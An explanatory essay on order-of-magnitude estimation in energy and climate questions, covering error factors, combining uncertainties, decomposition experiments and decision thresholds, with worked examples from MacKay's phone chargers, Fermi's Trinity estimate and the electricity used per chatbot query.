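# Order-of-magnitude estimation in climate and energy questions

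## What an order-of-magnitude estimate is and what is claimed for it

A commuter drives about 50 km a day in a car that covers about 12 km on a litre of petrol, and a litre of petrol holds about 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. Driving therefore costs the commuter

50 km per day ÷ 12 km per litre × 10 kWh per litre ≈ 40 kWh per day.

David MacKay (2008), in *Sustainable Energy*, starts with this sum when he adds up the energy that a fairly well-off person in Britain uses. The inputs are inexact, but the answer is good enough to compare driving with leaving a phone charger plugged in, which the BBC had been urging its audience to stop doing. An idle charger draws about half a watt, or 0.012 kWh a day, so the car uses roughly three thousand times as much energy. If the commute were half as long and the charger drew twice as much power, the car would still use more than 800 times as much.

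An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. An order-of-magnitude estimate is meant to be right within a factor of about ten, and people usually make one by multiplying a few rough inputs, as MacKay does here. "Fermi estimate" and "back-of-the-envelope calculation" mean much the same thing. *Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science* (Loretan, Delaval and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using approximate data and calculations on questions that are otherwise hard to answer, with results often good to the nearest power of ten. *Order of Magnitude Calculations*, from the University of British Columbia (UBC), explains it to students as getting the number of zeros right. For example, someone looking round a hockey stadium can tell without counting that the crowd is in the thousands, rather than the hundreds or tens of thousands.

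Those descriptions allow different amounts of error. Rounding to the nearest power of ten allows an error of only a factor of about 3 in either direction (the square root of ten is 3.2), whereas "within a factor of ten" means the commuter's 40 kWh could be anything from 4 to 400. It is better to state the error as a number, the error factor k, by which the estimate may be too high or too low. If k = 10, the true value probably lies between a tenth of the estimate and ten times it. If k = 2, the commuter probably uses between 20 and 80 kWh a day.

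Errors of this sort are easiest to picture on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. The values 4, 40 and 400 are equally spaced, and an error factor is a fixed distance to either side of the estimate. On an ordinary scale, "40 plus or minus 360" has the right upper end, but its lower end is negative, which an amount of petrol can't be. MacKay plots the history of coal on a logarithmic scale because world production grew 800-fold between 1769 and 2006. He remarks that an ordinary axis large enough to show the early growth would have required a book a metre tall.

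### Units

Energy, measured in kilowatt-hours, is an amount, like a volume of water. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, like the flow from a tap. Most of the reference quantities below are MacKay's, but the world total comes from Michael Nielsen (2019), whose notes use rough costs of removing carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air for "bounding the difficulty of the problem".

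| Unit | Meaning | Something of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| Watt (W) | Power of one joule per second | An idle phone charger draws half a watt, a toaster 1,000 W |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | Energy from 1,000 W running for an hour | A toaster on for an hour, or a 40 W bulb on for a day |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | A billion kWh | Six weeks' output of a nuclear power station delivering a billion watts |
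| Tonne of CO2 (t) | 1,000 kg of the gas | A return intercontinental flight emits nearly 2 t per passenger |
| Gigatonne of CO2 (Gt) | A billion tonnes | The world emitted almost 40 Gt a year in the late 2010s |

Some climate figures also include methane and other greenhouse gases. Analysts convert each gas into the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over 100 years, and give the total in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

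### Where the practice comes from

Fermi problems are named after the Italian-American physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for this kind of estimate and liked to surprise his students with them. The best known asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. In *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, NASA sets out how he would solve it. Chicago has about 3 million people, so at four people per family it has 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, services 1,000 a year, so the city needs about 150 tuners.

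NASA says the estimate is likely off by a factor of 2 or 3 and certainly by well under a factor of ten, which would rule out 15 tuners or 1,500. That may be right, but NASA gives no count of real tuners to check it against, and the calculation rests on an unstated assumption that every piano is tuned once a year. If owners called the tuner every third year, the estimate would fall from 150 to 50. Conrad (2017), writing for physics students in *Physics Puzzler*, expects only agreement within an order of magnitude, which seems the safer claim.

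Fermi's most famous estimate can be checked against measurements. On 16 July 1945 he watched Trinity, the first test of a nuclear weapon, from about ten miles away. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he describes dropping small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the passage of the blast wave. The blast shifted them about 2½ metres, from which he estimated a yield of 10 kilotons of TNT. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official yield was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 kilotons from 1963. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby and colleagues (2021) analysed thirteen samples of glass left by the explosion and estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons, about 2.5 times Fermi's figure.

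Fermi never explained how he converted the movement of the paper into tonnage. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, attempts to reconstruct the calculation. The displacement of the paper, together with a theoretical value for the thickness of the blast wave, gives the peak speed of the moving air, about 3.4 metres per second. That speed implies that the wave carried about 1.5 kilotons of energy when it passed him. But much of the bomb's energy had by then gone into heat and radiation, so Fermi also needed the fraction that remained in the wave. A formula that he probably knew from wartime work at Los Alamos gives 0.15, and 1.5 divided by 0.15 is 10 kilotons. A numerical calculation in a 1947 Los Alamos report gives a fraction of only 0.016, which would have led him to about 90 kilotons. On this account, the result depended at least as much on good theory for that fraction, the one input nobody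 could have guessed from experience, as on the scraps of paper. Katz treats the 10 kilotons as a lower bound, because the blast excludes the energy that the bomb radiated away, and adds that it was "sufficient to declare Trinity a success".

Physicists later taught estimation as a subject. Peter Goldreich and Sterl Phinney taught a class in it at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and Mahajan (1998), in *Order of Magnitude Physics*, based the first chapters of a textbook on their course. Phinney was still teaching it in spring 2025, according to the syllabus, *Back of the Envelope, Ph 101 Order of Magnitude Physics* (2025). At the University of Maryland, Redish (2020), in *Using math in physics*, put an estimation problem in every homework and exam and gave most of the marks for the reasoning. A student who stated without explanation that a lawn has a million blades of grass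 per square metre got no marks, while one who reached the same number by picturing a thumb on the grass and estimating ten blades per centimetre, and therefore a hundred per square centimetre, got full marks.

MacKay brought the method into arguments about energy policy. In Britain in 2006, a former environment minister was insisting that only renewables could deliver the necessary cuts in emissions, while a former head of the government's information service called anyone who relied on them "an enemy of the people". MacKay blamed such quarrels on a lack of numbers. People said that the country had a huge amount of wind and waves, but did not ask how that compared with its huge consumption. He wanted "numbers, not adjectives", and rough enough to remember. The world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 were about 34 Gt of CO2-equivalent, or 5 to 6 tonnes for each of 6 billion people. A reader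 who knows that a return intercontinental flight emits nearly 2 tonnes per passenger can then see that one trip equals more than a third of an average person's annual emissions.

Others have continued this practice. Cosentino Lagomarsino (2023) applies what he calls the "Fermi approach" to climate data for general readers in *Back-of-the-envelope climate change*. The University of Cambridge's *Direct Air Capture*, a rough check on machines that remove CO2 from the air, opens with MacKay's slogan and uses figures for 2024.

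### The argument for relying on rough answers

Most of these authors practise the method without defending it at length. MacKay comes closest to a defence. He says that his rough answers are accurate enough to inform a conversation, and that his book is about "factors of 2 and factors of 10". Spelled out, the case for letting such answers settle practical questions has three premises:

1. A few rough inputs give an answer within a factor of five to ten.
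2. Many practical questions turn on ratios larger than that.
3. The true error is of the kind that an error factor describes.

If all three hold, the rough answer settles those questions. But any of the three can fail while the other two hold.

Rough inputs give an answer within a factor of ten only when the estimator knows something about every one of them. Everyday knowledge can be enough. MacKay pretends not to know how much energy petrol contains and uses the figure on a pack of butter, since both consist mostly of long hydrocarbon chains. Allowing for butter being a little lighter than water, he gets 7 kWh per litre, against a true value of 10. But Redish found that the figures students half remembered from school were nearly always wildly wrong. Everyday knowledge is also no help in estimating the fraction of a bomb's energy that remains in the blast at ten miles, for which the two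 Los Alamos values differ ninefold.

Some questions involve ratios too small for an order-of-magnitude estimate to settle. UBC gives an example where the ratio is large enough: no plausible error could reverse the ranking of the energy needed to make a paper plate and the energy needed to make a car. It advises against the method when two quantities are within an order of magnitude of each other. MacKay concedes that a 5% rise in costs can decide whether a new renewable technology succeeds, so he sets current costs aside and looks at physical limits. Redish tells of a student who arrived with a friend to collect free concert tickets and found a long queue. The friend wanted to go home, but the student estimated that about 150 people were waiting for 400 tickets, so they stayed and got in. Because the ratio of tickets to people was only about 2.7, a headcount accurate to a factor of ten would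 have been useless. Her estimate worked because counting a queue in blocks is much more accurate than that.

The argument's use of "many" needs evidence, and classroom examples are poor evidence because a teacher demonstrating the method will naturally choose things that are far apart, such as a paper plate and a car. Energy and climate decisions are not selected this way, and finding out how far apart the options are requires an estimate.

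The remaining premise concerns the kind of error. An error factor describes doubt about the size of a number. Suppose the commuter knows only that her car's fuel economy is between 6 and 24 km per litre. Her daily driving then uses between about 20 and 80 kWh, which is an error factor of 2 around 40 kWh, and a few petrol receipts would narrow the range. This is parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form she takes as given. Now suppose she does not know whether she will drive, cycle or catch a train. A better figure for fuel economy would not resolve that, because the formula itself may be wrong. If she cycles, she burns no petrol, and no error factor applied to 40 kWh can give zero. This is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which terms, feedbacks, growth laws or boundaries belong in the model.

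Even very able scientists have been misled by a model of the wrong form. Loretan and colleagues recount how William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated in the second half of the nineteenth century that the Earth was between 10 and 100 million years old. Geologists thought this far too short, and Darwin's theory needed much longer. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, at least 45 times Kelvin's estimate. Kelvin had modeled it as a cooling solid with no internal heat source and no convection, and better measurements could not have corrected for those omissions. Climate estimates can go wrong in a similar way. In *Climate technology primer*, Adam Marblestone wanted to use rough calculations to tell whether an idea was "definitely crazy, or might just be possible", but he soon found it unclear even what "functional form" the effect of CO2 on the planet's heat balance should take.

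## Splitting a quantity into factors and adding up the errors

Whether a few rough inputs can give an answer within a factor of ten depends on how the estimator splits the problem and how the errors in the pieces combine. The usual method is decomposition, which means writing the unknown quantity as a product of factors that are each easier to judge than the whole. The electricity a chatbot uses to answer one query is a good example, because outsiders estimated it from factors before the largest companies published their own figures.

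### The electricity behind one chatbot query

In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a query, taking OpenAI's main model of the time, GPT-4o, as typical. A language model produces text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word. Its parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens in the answer gives the total number of operations. Dividing that total by the speed of the chips gives the computing time, and multiplying by the power they draw gives the energy.

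| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 500 tokens (about 400 words) | Real chats averaged under 270 tokens, rounded up for caution |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | A guess of 400 billion in total, with a quarter in use at a time |
| Peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip | 989 trillion operations per second | Manufacturer's specification |
| Utilisation (share of peak speed achieved) | 10% | Prices charged for running similar models |
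| Maximum power per chip, with its share of the server and building | 1,500 W | 700 W for the chip itself, plus overheads |
| Average power draw | 70% of the maximum | Experiments by a Microsoft team |

The calculation then takes three lines:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations

10¹⁴ operations ÷ (989 trillion per second × 10%) ≈ 1 second on one chip

1 second × 1,500 W × 70% = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 watt-hours (Wh)

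These inputs vary a lot in quality. The peak speed comes from a specification sheet and is hardly in doubt. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks its figure for the total could be off by a factor of two. The share in use is a further guess. The utilisation figure is based on prices. Companies that run the open model Llama 3.1 405B for customers charged about $3.50 per million tokens, but the chip time would have cost only 22 cents if the chips had run at full speed. If the price covered only chip time, utilisation would be about 6%. Some of the price is presumably profit, so 10% is a reasonable round number.

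Until then most people had quoted 3 Wh, ten times as much. That figure comes from Alex de Vries (2023), who in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* converted an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the analysts SemiAnalysis into energy. SemiAnalysis had assumed 175 billion parameters, an older Nvidia chip, 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output, and de Vries assumed that each chip drew its full 800 W. Two thousand tokens is four times Epoch AI's 500, and 175 billion parameters is 1.75 times its 100 billion, so those two inputs account for a factor of seven and everything else for the remaining factor of about 1.4. The biggest mistake was probably the assumed length of the answer, since few users want 1,500 words in reply to a typical question.

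Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) give a different explanation in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They attribute the 3 Wh figure to outdated assumptions and unrealistic conditions, including a lack of batching (running many users' queries through the same chips together). By their calculation, estimates that ignore such basics are 4 to 20 times too high. In this case, though, batching can explain little of the overestimate, because the length of the answer and the size of the model account for most of it.

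For their own estimate, Oviedo and colleagues replaced the model's size, the peak speed and the utilisation with a single input, the tokens per second that a server produces in benchmark tests. They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and building overhead, and got a median of 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Engineers can measure tokens per second directly, but two of the benchmarks the team collected for the same model, with the same input and output lengths, differ by a factor of 1.8.

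The companies' own figures are close to these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but did not explain the number. Hannah Ritchie wonders in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Sustainability by numbers, 2025) whether Altman relied on Epoch AI's analysis, in which case his figure is not independent confirmation of it. Google's figure is better documented. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines behind the company's Gemini chatbot and got 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, their host processors and memory 0.06, and idle machines and building overheads 0.02 each. The figure excludes training the model.

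The four figures all fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, but some of this agreement is luck. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that the published numbers cover different workloads and different parts of the system, and that some are averages and others medians. If Elsworth and colleagues had counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, they would have reported 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24. Those two results differ by a factor of 2.4, while the highest of the four figures is only 1.4 times the lowest. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also have an interest in a low number.

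The quantity being estimated also changes quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. On that evidence, 3 Wh was a reasonable estimate when de Vries made it, but it was too high by a factor of ten within a year or two.

### How independent errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, one good to within a factor of 3 and the other three to within a factor of 10. If all four were too low by the full amount, the answer would be too low by a factor of 3 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000, which would make it useless. But that requires four large errors in the same direction. If each error factor gives a 90% range, each input has a 5% chance that its true value lies above the range. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

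To find the realistic total, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. When independent errors add, their variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). Now suppose that each input has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell curve. A 90% range then always extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle, so the logarithms of the error factors combine just as standard deviations do:

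(log k)² = (log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + (log k₃)² + …

This is called adding in quadrature. In the example, the base-ten logarithms are 0.48, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add to 3.23, whose square root is 1.80, and 10 to the power 1.80 is about 60. Inputs that the estimator divides by, such as the speed of a chip, count the same way, because division only changes the sign of the logarithm.

A factor of 60 is much better than 3,000, but it is still far too wide for an order-of-magnitude estimate. To keep the total within a factor of ten, four inputs must each be good to about a factor of 3 (which gives 9), or ten inputs to about a factor of 2 (also 9). The least certain inputs contribute most of the total error, so extra research should go to the worst one. In the example, learning the best-known input exactly would reduce the total only from 63 to 54, whereas narrowing an input known only to within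 a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 would reduce it to 33.

For Epoch AI's estimate, plausible error factors might be 2 for the length of the answer, 3 for the active parameters, 3 for utilisation and 1.5 for power. These combine to just under 6, which gives a range of about 0.05 to 1.7 Wh. Epoch AI's own results range from 0.1 to 4 Wh under different assumptions.

### Errors that share a cause

Quadrature works only if the errors are independent. When a single mistake pushes several inputs the same way, the logarithms add directly and the error factors multiply. If the three tens in the example all come from one cause, they make a factor of 1,000 between them, and the total is about 1,100 instead of 60. For partly related errors in two inputs, the formula gains a term:

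(log k)² = (log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + 2ρ (log k₁)(log k₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 (they always offset each other) to 1 (they always move together). Two errors of a factor of 10 each combine to a factor of 26 if they are independent, 54 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1.

Caution often pushes errors in the same direction, and errors chosen that way cannot be expected to cancel. Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for its estimate, which it describes as pessimistic. It assumed 500 tokens, though real chats averaged under 270, and 400 billion total parameters, though its best guess was 200 billion. Using the lower values for both reduces the answer from 0.3 Wh to about 0.08 Wh. If the true figure for GPT-4o was around 0.3 Wh, some other input, perhaps utilisation, must have been too optimistic.

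Physical links between inputs can be less harmful. A busy server draws more power, but it also produces more tokens per second. Since the calculation multiplies by power and divides by speed, an error that raises both largely cancels. When Oviedo and colleagues built the link into their simulation, the median rose by only 3% for ordinary queries and 20% for very long ones. (Errors that two options share can also cancel when someone compares the options.)

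Errors in different factors can offset each other, so an accurate total is weak evidence that each factor is right. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used by the chips alone, and its results for four sizes of model are within 5 to 27% of measured values. But it counts six operations per parameter for each token, which is the usual count for training a model and is higher because training takes more work per token than running the model. Epoch AI counts two. If two is right, the paper's count is three times too high, and its totals are still close because Vartziotis and colleagues fitted other parts of the formula to measurements from the same study they used to test it.

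### The mean and the median

Multiplying the middle values of several lognormal inputs gives the median of the answer, so the truth is as likely to lie above the estimate as below it. The mean is higher. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10, but its average is about 50. For a lognormal distribution

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, 1.645σ equals ln 10, or 2.30. That makes σ 1.40, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The gap grows quickly with the error factor. It is only 9% at k = 2 and 25% at k = 3, but at k = 60 the mean is more than twenty times the median. By then it depends almost entirely on extreme values about which the estimator knows very little, so it deserves less trust than the median.

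The median describes a typical query, but a company planning its electricity supply needs the total, which is the number of queries multiplied by the mean. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.73 Wh per query. Without their allowance for idle machines and networking, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times their median of 0.31 Wh. A planner who multiplied the median by a billion would get 0.31 GWh, less than half of what the system needs. If a tenth of the queries required long chains of reasoning, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, although the median would hardly change.

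Epoch AI multiplies 0.3 Wh by a billion messages a day to get an average demand of 12.5 megawatts, which is correct only if 0.3 Wh is the mean energy per message. The mean may be close to that, given that the estimate assumed a generously long answer, but the calculation does not establish it.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and that share varies a lot over time. The median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but the total depends heavily on those high-energy prompts. They also calculate the median in an unusual way. They work out the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The figure could therefore drop suddenly when a model that uses less energy starts serving the middle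 prompt, even if no model had become more efficient. This may explain some of the 33-fold fall. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines.

The distinction between the mean and the median also applies to a single unknown number if the harm grows in proportion to it. Someone setting aside money for a cost that could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate should budget for the mean, but can use the median if the only question is whether the cost is more likely to be above or below some level.

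### Whether splitting a problem makes people more accurate

All of this assumes that people judge the factors better than they judge the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested this on 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). One question was how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half the students answered it directly. The other half answered easier questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many they smoked a day, from which the researchers could work out an answer. The researchers scored each answer by the factor by which it was too high or too low.

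Two groups of students answered five questions and a third group answered three of them, giving 13 comparisons. Decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine and worse in one, by a trivial amount. On tobacco, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition made almost no difference for the number of American families, which the students already knew to within a factor of about 1.3. It also failed to produce usable estimates of how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. The median error fell from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. It is hard to see which sub-question would have led anyone to the correct answer of 66.5 million.

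MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988 with 16 questions and also concluded that decomposition helps. But MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed the data in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) and found that the benefit depended on the question. For six questions where the answers were very large and people disagreed widely, such as the amount of mail that post offices handle, decomposition cut the typical error from 99 to 3. For five questions with smaller answers and less disagreement, such as the number of physicians, it raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3. These are errors in each group's pooled estimate, in which individual mistakes partly cancel, so one person decomposing the first kind of question alone would usually have an error larger than 3.

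MacGregor and Armstrong then recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and assigned them at random to answer directly or in parts. The table gives the typical individual's error for each of the ten questions. The answers to the first six are in the millions or billions, and the answers to the last four are about 4,000 or less.

| Question | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|
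| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
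| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the problem helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones, although only one of those three results, for Argentine immigrants, was statistically clear. In that problem, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. The middle half of people's answers spanned a factor of ten, both when they estimated the whole directly and when they estimated each part. By the quadrature rule, even two independent parts with that spread would produce a combined spread of a factor of 26. The actual spread was a factor of about 140, and MacGregor and Armstrong note that the errors were not independent. Even for the population of the United States, which is easy to look up, people's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two.

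The results weaken the claim that rough inputs reliably give an answer within a factor of ten. Even for the large numbers, where decomposition is supposed to work best, the typical error when people estimated in parts was below a factor of ten on only three of the six questions. However, these were ordinary people working from memory. An estimator with good reference data should do considerably better. Epoch AI, for example, could look up the speed of a chip and the length of real chats.

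People were also far too confident. Those who answered in parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. For direct answers, the figures were 39% and 11%. If people are similarly overconfident about their inputs, the total error they calculate in quadrature will be too small. For example, if an estimator believes each of four inputs is good to a factor of 2, the combined error comes out as a factor of 4, but if each is only good to a factor of 4, the combined error is a factor of 16.

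In most of these experiments the researchers wrote the sub-questions. Outside an experiment, estimators have to come up with their own, which may be harder. When Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to split up two problems themselves, those students did worse than 11 others who received a ready-made version, though the groups were too small to show a significant difference. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* that people can learn to build useful decompositions, but that one wrong fact can seriously bias the result.

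Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that a later review by MacGregor found an overall 42% reduction in error under high uncertainty, across 15 tests in three studies. That is useful but much smaller than a fall from 99 to 3. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), recommends splitting a problem only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and suggests estimating the same quantity by several different decompositions. For the energy used by a chatbot query, Epoch AI counted operations and got 0.30 Wh, while Oviedo and colleagues counted tokens per second and got 0.31 Wh. These estimates are not fully independent, because both assume H100 chips and both take the 70% power draw partly from the same Microsoft experiments.

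## Comparing the estimate with the point at which the decision changes

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a chatbot query could be wrong by a factor of nearly 6. Whether that is too much depends on the decision. Suppose a woman in Britain sends ten queries a day and would cut back if they used more than 1% of her electricity. Britain uses about 10 kWh of electricity a day per person, so her queries would reach 1% if each one used 10 Wh. This is the threshold, the value at which her best choice changes. The margin, R, is the ratio of the threshold to the estimate, which here is about 33. Even if a query used six times the estimate, or 1.8 Wh, she would have no reason to cut back.

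In general, a rough estimate settles a question when its margin R is larger than its error factor k.

### The probability of being on the right side

Suppose that the true value has a lognormal distribution with the estimate as its median. On a scale of natural logarithms, the distance between the estimate and the threshold is ln R. Dividing this distance by σ expresses it in standard deviations, so the probability that the true value is on the same side of the threshold as the estimate is

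Φ(ln R / σ), with σ = ln k / 1.645,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For k = 10, σ is 1.40. A margin of 3 puts the threshold 1.10 ÷ 1.40 = 0.78 standard deviations away, which gives a probability of 78%.

| Margin R | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 69% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 67% |
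| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

When R equals k, the probability is 95%, because a 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Even a very poor estimate can settle a question if the margin is large enough. Combining the four rough inputs in the previous section gave k = 60, and with that k a margin of 1,000 still gives a probability of 99.7%.

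The threshold is often an estimate too. If the two errors are independent, they combine in quadrature on a log scale. An estimate good to a factor of 10 and a threshold good to a factor of 3 have a combined error factor of about 13, so the margin between them has to be larger than that.

The percentages are accurate only if k is. The overconfident estimator in the previous section, who calculated k = 4 when the true figure was 16, would feel 95% sure with a margin of 4, but the real probability would be 79%. Because such overconfidence is common, it seems wise to treat a question as settled only when the margin is several times larger than k.

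### Unequal costs and the value of a better estimate

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but often one is much more expensive. Suppose a grid company expects a new data centre to draw 20 megawatts (MW), with k = 10, and the local transformer will fail above 50 MW. The margin is 2.5, and the chance that demand will exceed 50 MW is 26%. If both mistakes counted equally, the company would leave the transformer alone. But if a replacement costs £1 million and a failure would cost £10 million, leaving it alone has an expected cost of £2.6 million, so the company should replace it.

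With these costs, replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. For k = 10, the chance reaches 10% at an estimate of 8.3 MW, so the unequal costs lower the point at which the company should act from 50 MW to 8.3 MW. If the company knew the demand to within a factor of 2, that point would be 29 MW, and an estimate of 20 MW would justify keeping the existing transformer.

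Grid companies have to make choices like this with poor information. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), data centres and other large users in Texas had asked the state's grid operator for more than 230 gigawatts (GW) of connections by January 2026. The grid's record demand was 85 GW. Developers may build only a limited and uncertain share of those projects.

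A more precise estimate is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. In the transformer example, if the company could learn the exact demand in advance, it would spend £1 million in 26% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of £0.26 million. That is £0.74 million less than replacing the transformer regardless, so £0.74 million is the most it should pay for the information. Decision analysts call this maximum the value of information, and Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966. If the original estimate had been 0.5 MW, a margin of 100, the chance of exceeding 50 MW would be about 1 in 2,000. The company would then leave the transformer alone, and exact information would be worth only about £4,500.

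The margin rule therefore works only when neither mistake costs far more than the other. When R equals k, the chance of being wrong is 5%, so the rule leads to the right decision unless one mistake costs more than 19 times as much as the other. If a transformer failure would cost £10 billion, even a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure would have an expected cost of £5 million, and the company should replace the transformer despite the margin of 100.

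### Phone chargers and chatbots

A commuter's car uses about 3,300 times as much energy as an idle phone charger. To decide which deserves attention, the threshold is the point where the two are equal, so R is 3,300. With a combined error factor of 10, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 300 million that the charger uses more. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since a misread label is far more likely, but the question is settled. MacKay makes the same comparison without a formula. He notes that going without the charger for a day saves as much energy as the car uses in one second, and going without it for a year saves the energy in one hot bath.

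The margin is much smaller when the question is whether unplugging the same charger is worth the time. MacKay notes that some older chargers draw 3 W, and that switching one off would save £3 a year at 2008 prices. Switching off a modern half-watt charger would save about 50p. At two seconds a day, unplugging takes 12 minutes a year, so it saves about £15 per hour of effort with the old charger and £2.50 with the new one. For someone who values spare time at £6 an hour, only the old charger is worth unplugging. Both results are within a factor of about 2.5 of the point where the decision changes, and a few extra seconds a day could reverse the one for the old charger.

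People often answer MacKay's comparison with "every little helps", to which he replies that "if everyone does a little, we'll achieve only a little." He cites a Conservative Party policy paper, which calculated that Britain's 25 million phone chargers, left plugged in at 1 W each, would use enough electricity for 66,000 homes. The sum is correct, but the chargers belong to about 25 million homes, and 66,000 is a quarter of one percent of those. Multiplying by the population makes the saving sound bigger, but it multiplies everything else too, so the margin stays the same. MacKay accepts that small amounts matter when they all go to one place, as when a million people each give £10 to one accident victim, who receives £10 million. Energy savings are different because they are spread across households that each still use far more than they save.

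The same reasoning supports small savings when they are cheap. A charger that draws 0.5 W instead of 3 W saves its owner about £2.50 a year. If the better circuit adds 50p to the price, it is worth buying, whether for one household or for 25 million.

Hannah Ritchie calculates in Sustainability by numbers that ten chatbot queries a day at 0.3 Wh each use about 0.03% of the average Briton's electricity. At the older figure of 3 Wh each, they would use 0.3%. Both are well below 1%, so the advice to the woman in the example is the same, but she should be more confident in it with the newer figure. With k = 6, the chance that ten queries a day use less than 1% is about 87% on the old estimate and over 99.9% on the new one.

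Estimates of the carbon emissions from a query differ even more. Ritchie had earlier used 2 grams of CO2, while Google reports 0.03 grams, nearly 70 times less, partly because it counts the clean electricity it has contracted to buy. Even at 2 grams, ten queries a day would add only 0.17% to the average Briton's carbon footprint, and Google's figure would make that addition smaller still.

This does not hold for every user. For someone who sends 100 queries a day, 0.3 Wh per query comes to 0.3% of a Briton's electricity use and 3 Wh comes to 3%. These results fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold, so that user needs the better estimate. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that an average household in the United States, where households use more electricity, would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its use.

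### How far people misjudge energy use

People would not need the arithmetic if intuition already ranked these things correctly. Attari, DeKay and colleagues (2010), in *Public perception of energy consumption and savings*, tested the intuition of 505 Americans. Attari (2009) describes the design in her doctoral thesis. She recruited participants through Craigslist advertisements in seven metropolitan areas and paid each a $10 gift certificate, so the sample was not representative of the country. Pretests had shown that many people could not work in kilowatt-hours. She therefore told participants that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour and asked them to give other answers in the same units.

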